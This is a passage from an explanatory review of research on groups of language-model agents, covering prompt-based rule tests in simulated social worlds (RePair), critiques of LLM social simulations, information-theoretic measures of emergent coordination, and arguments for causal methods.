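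The reply is most convincing about the bias. The literature on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, and a model repeating a known ending would not give up an established convention. The reply is less convincing about agreement itself, because the models' training may well explain why they keep a letter that worked. This matters if the result is used as evidence about how human conventions form, but much less if the aim is to predict what a group of these agents will do.

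### Adding one rule to a simulated world

In the naming game, the researchers let the agents decide how to play. To test a particular rule, they would have to write it into the prompt. Schelling's households, for example, moved when the share of like neighbours fell below a set number. If a prompt says only that a family would rather not live mostly among people unlike itself, when the family moves will depend on the language model.

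Liu and colleagues developed a method for testing such sentences, called RePair:

1. Calibrate a simulated world without the rule. Check that it runs correctly, that agents can take the relevant actions, and that the outcome has room to rise or fall.
2. Write the rule as a sentence, record a prediction about its effect, and prepare other wordings with the same meaning.
3. Run the world with the sentence and without it, keeping the model, the agents' profiles and the starting conditions the same. Subtract one outcome from the other, and repeat with other models and wordings.
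4. Read the traces, which are the full records of prompts and replies, to see whether the agents behaved as the proposed explanation requires.

Calibration affected whether simulated households decided to move. When they could take as many actions as they liked, they spent their time chatting and doing chores, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs, compared with all six when they had to pick one action at a time. By reading the traces, the team also found that the program had failed to carry out some of the moves, and fixed the problem.

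The researchers tested 23 rules in four worlds. A configuration is one combination of model and wordings, and a clear effect means that the 90% interval for the average change lies entirely on the predicted side of zero:

| World | Agents | Outcome | Configurations | Rules | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation | 32 households on one block | Gap between white and Black departure rates | 12 | 8 | 5 |
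| Public goods | 4 players with a shared project | Share of decisions to contribute | 268 | 5 | 3 |
| Polarisation | 4 people discussing a question | Shift in average opinion | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| Cascades | 16 players who keep changing groups | Credits contributed | 16 | 5 | 3 |

If none of the 23 rules had any effect, about one would pass by chance. Twelve passed, which is strong evidence that a sentence in each agent's prompt can change what the group does.

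With no added rule, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left the simulated block in each half-year, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Adding a dislike of living beside unlike families widened the gap to 6.8 points, and adding an aversion to being outnumbered widened it to 6.0. Liu and colleagues still ranked the aversion to being outnumbered first, because they divide a rule's average effect by how much the effect varies between configurations. Adding a wish for children to grow up among different kinds of people narrowed the gap to 0.7 points.

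Households in one condition were told that getting to know new neighbours improved their opinion of them. The rule was meant to reduce the gap by increasing contact, but the traces showed that these households directed only 34% of their actions toward neighbours, compared with 43% without the rule. The lack of a clear effect is therefore weak evidence about whether contact reduces segregation.

### Punishment without cooperation

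The public-goods world was tested by far the most, with 67 configurations for each of four models. Four players each get 20 credits per period and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every credit contributed returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gains 0.6 while the contributor loses 0.6. Players can then pay to reduce one another's credits as punishment.

Players given no added rule contributed in 84.8% of their decisions. Telling them to take whichever option left them the most credits cut this by 78.6 percentage points, the largest effect in the study but also the least surprising, since the instruction nearly determines the choice. Telling them to contribute about as much as they expected from others raised it by 12.0 points.

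In experiments with people, the chance to punish keeps contributions high. The simulated players contributed less often over time even though they could punish, and about half of their punishments went to players who had given at least the average for their table. When a rule made them more willing to spend credits to make a point, they punished more than three times as often. They contributed slightly less often but gave more credits on average, so the two measures of cooperation moved in opposite directions.

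Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 268 configurations to see how many they had needed. Eight were enough to identify the rule with the strongest effect every time. But even with 40, the conclusions about all five rules matched those from the full set only 80% of the time, mainly because the effect of one rule, inequity aversion, was close to zero.

### Rewording a rule, and effects that come too early

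Inequity aversion is a dislike of ending up with less than others. A player could act on it by punishing those who keep their credits, or by keeping more credits too. Liu and colleagues wrote the rule in 26 ways intended to have the same meaning. Half of them moved the contribution rate in the opposite direction to the prediction. A study that used only one wording could have reported an effect in either direction.

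Some of this disagreement must be chance. Each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 configurations, and if a rule has no average effect, about half its wordings will seem to raise contributions and half to lower them. Moving the sentence gives more direct evidence that presentation matters. Placing the same sentence near the beginning of a player's profile instead of at the end lowered its estimated effect by 10.9 percentage points, from almost nothing to a clear reduction in contributions. The rule about matching others' contributions lost about two-thirds of its effect in the same test. By contrast, every wording of the instruction to maximise credits greatly reduced contributions.

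The experiment therefore measures the effect of a sentence in the prompt, which may differ from the effect of the attitude it describes. A programmer who changes a threshold in Schelling's model knows exactly how each household's rule has changed, but a researcher who adds a sentence to a prompt has to infer the agents' rule from what they do.

In the cascade world, 16 players sit at four tables and change places every period so no two meet twice. Between periods, a screen shows each player what the people at their previous table gave. The researchers wanted to know whether generosity would spread from table to table.

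Adding a rule that players tended to do what those around them were doing raised the average contribution across all five periods by 1.76 credits. Copying can't explain most of this increase, because players with the rule already gave 1.6 credits more in the first period (7.3 compared with 5.7), before they had seen what others gave. Perhaps the rule raised contributions by implying that other players would be generous.

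Liu and colleagues found early effects for all three rules that worked in this world. They point out that generosity could still have spread later, and that testing this would require changing what players can see. One group could play with the usual screen and another with a blank one, both under the same rule. If the rule raised contributions equally in the two groups, contagion would not have contributed to the increase.

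In the polarisation world, a rule that encouraged people to say what they really thought raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per discussion, but it did not make opinions clearly more extreme, and most groups compromised.

### Simulated people and real societies

Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the worlds they simulated. Other researchers have used language-model agents to stand in for voters, shoppers and social media users, and critics doubt that these simulations explain how people behave.

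Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such studies. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Even comparisons with real data often tested the wrong thing. A social media simulation might produce posts that read like real ones, but a study of how a ranking algorithm spreads anger needs to test whether the agents react to posts as people do.

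Their deeper objection is that replacing the short rule in Schelling's model with a neural network makes the agents more lifelike but hides the step that the model was supposed to explain. Schelling's model resembles no real city, but it is useful because a reader can follow each step from the rule to the segregation. Matched runs like those in RePair can show that a sentence changed the result, but not why the language model responded to it as it did.

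Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, focus on the lack of variety among simulated people. Language models tend to give typical answers, so a simulated crowd may have the right average but too few unusual members. In a game where players guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 often picked the numbers popular with people, such as 33 and 50, but rarely the less common ones.

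Replacing varied individuals with identical average ones can change the collective result completely. Suppose ten people will each join a protest once enough others have joined, and the numbers they require are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person starts alone, the second follows, and soon all ten have joined. If everyone instead requires the average of 4.5, nobody joins. Comparing only the averages would show no difference between the two groups.

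Wu and colleagues examined 21 well-known studies. Fourteen compared their simulations with outside evidence, usually human behaviour, and all 14 checked the average. Only nine checked the variation, and seven of those found less than among people. Studies also contradict one another. In one, older models kept cooperating with partners who often betrayed them, while in another, models never cooperated again after a single betrayal. Wu and colleagues would still use the simulations to look for broad patterns in a group, but they advise against drawing conclusions from exact proportions or from one agent's behaviour. This limit seems sensible, though a broad pattern can also depend on variation between individuals, as it does in the protest example.

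Neither criticism does much to weaken the naming-game study, because Flint Ashery and colleagues were studying language-model agents themselves, not using them as substitutes for people. Their results still need testing with newer models, mixed groups and more realistic networks to see whether they hold for other groups of AI agents.

### Measuring whether agents complement one another

People who build teams of language-model agents often say a team is more than the sum of its parts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tried to test this claim using measures from information theory, which quantify how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

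Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and that they succeed if their choices differ. Knowing one choice is no help in predicting success, but knowing both settles the matter. This is synergistic information, which is available only from the agents together. If the agents always made the same choice and success depended on what it was, either agent would reveal the answer, and the information would be redundant. Information that only one agent carries is unique. The total divides as follows:

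total information = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Researchers can measure how much A reveals, how much B reveals and how much they reveal together. Three measurements cannot determine four unknowns, so researchers also have to define redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of the amounts that A and B reveal separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that several definitions compete and that none is best for every purpose.

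In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55, ten agents that all guess the same number can't reach it, because their total is a multiple of 10. They have to guess different numbers, for example with five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

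Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, another gave each agent a personality as well, and the third also asked the agents to think about what others might do. One of his tests compares the group with its members:

score = information that the group's error gives about its next error − the sum of what each agent's guess gives about it

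A positive score means the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately. Scores tended to be positive with all three prompts, but only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the test at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. The evidence therefore comes from pooling many groups, and the test would be unreliable for diagnosing a single group.

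### What the shuffled records rule out

A group could get a high score just from its agents' separate habits or a shared drift, so Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. One kind of shuffle exchanges guesses between agents, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifts each agent's sequence of guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own habits but not the timing between agents. He also removed trends over time and tried a baseline model without coordination. These controls make it unlikely that habits or drift explain the whole result.

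These results do not show that the agents were adjusting to one another. All ten received the same feedback, which could make their guesses move together, just as two birds may both turn because of a hawk rather than each other. Shifting the records in time cannot rule this out, because it also breaks each agent's connection with the feedback. The two explanations are hard to separate because the feedback depends on everyone's guesses and is the only way one agent can influence another. A researcher could distinguish them by giving one group the feedback from another group's game. The agents would still share a signal, but they could no longer affect it.

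The effect of the prompts is easier to interpret because Riedl assigned them. When the prompt told agents to think about what others might do, groups of three agents carried more information about the total's next error than chance would explain. This did not happen with the other prompts. But the three agents together carried hardly more information than the best pair among them, and groups with this prompt did not solve the task significantly more often.

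Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted success on its own. This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles. The evidence that the prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

Riedl and Rosas want to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This would make claims about teamwork easier to test, but it is too narrow as a general definition. Once a group playing the naming game agrees on a letter, any one agent's choice reveals what the others use. Because that information is redundant, the definition would exclude the convention, even though it arose from interactions and no one wrote it into any agent's prompt.

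### The case for causal methods

In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue that causal methods should become central to the study of groups of language-model agents. A group's behaviour depends both on what its models learned in training and on the situation in which they meet. Researchers have to separate these influences to find out how a harmful habit spreads or which agents started it. So do developers who want to know how a new safety rule will affect a whole population.

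Ferrarotti and colleagues recognise that the agents' influence on one another complicates such research, as it does in a flock. But they see an advantage over research on people, because experimenters can change a prompt, replay an interaction and estimate what would have happened otherwise. They argue for a research programme but report no experiment. The committed agents in the naming game, the matched runs in RePair and the reruns that other researchers use to find mistakes in failed team tasks are better evidence that the approach works.

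Ferrarotti and colleagues also recommend transfer entropy, a measure of how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action. They hope to use it to identify leaders and followers. However, an agent that responds early to shared news can look like a leader by this measure. The time lags that researchers use to find leaders among fish have the same problem.

Investigators can replay an interaction only when someone controls the whole population. When agents belong to many different companies or users, an investigator may have only records of who communicated with whom. One study that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed looked for signs that similar agents tend to be connected on Chirper.ai, a social network of language-model agents. Such a pattern could arise because agents seek out others like themselves, because connected agents become more alike, or because similar agents run on the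 same model. A network's operator could investigate by randomly choosing which posts each cluster of connected agents sees.
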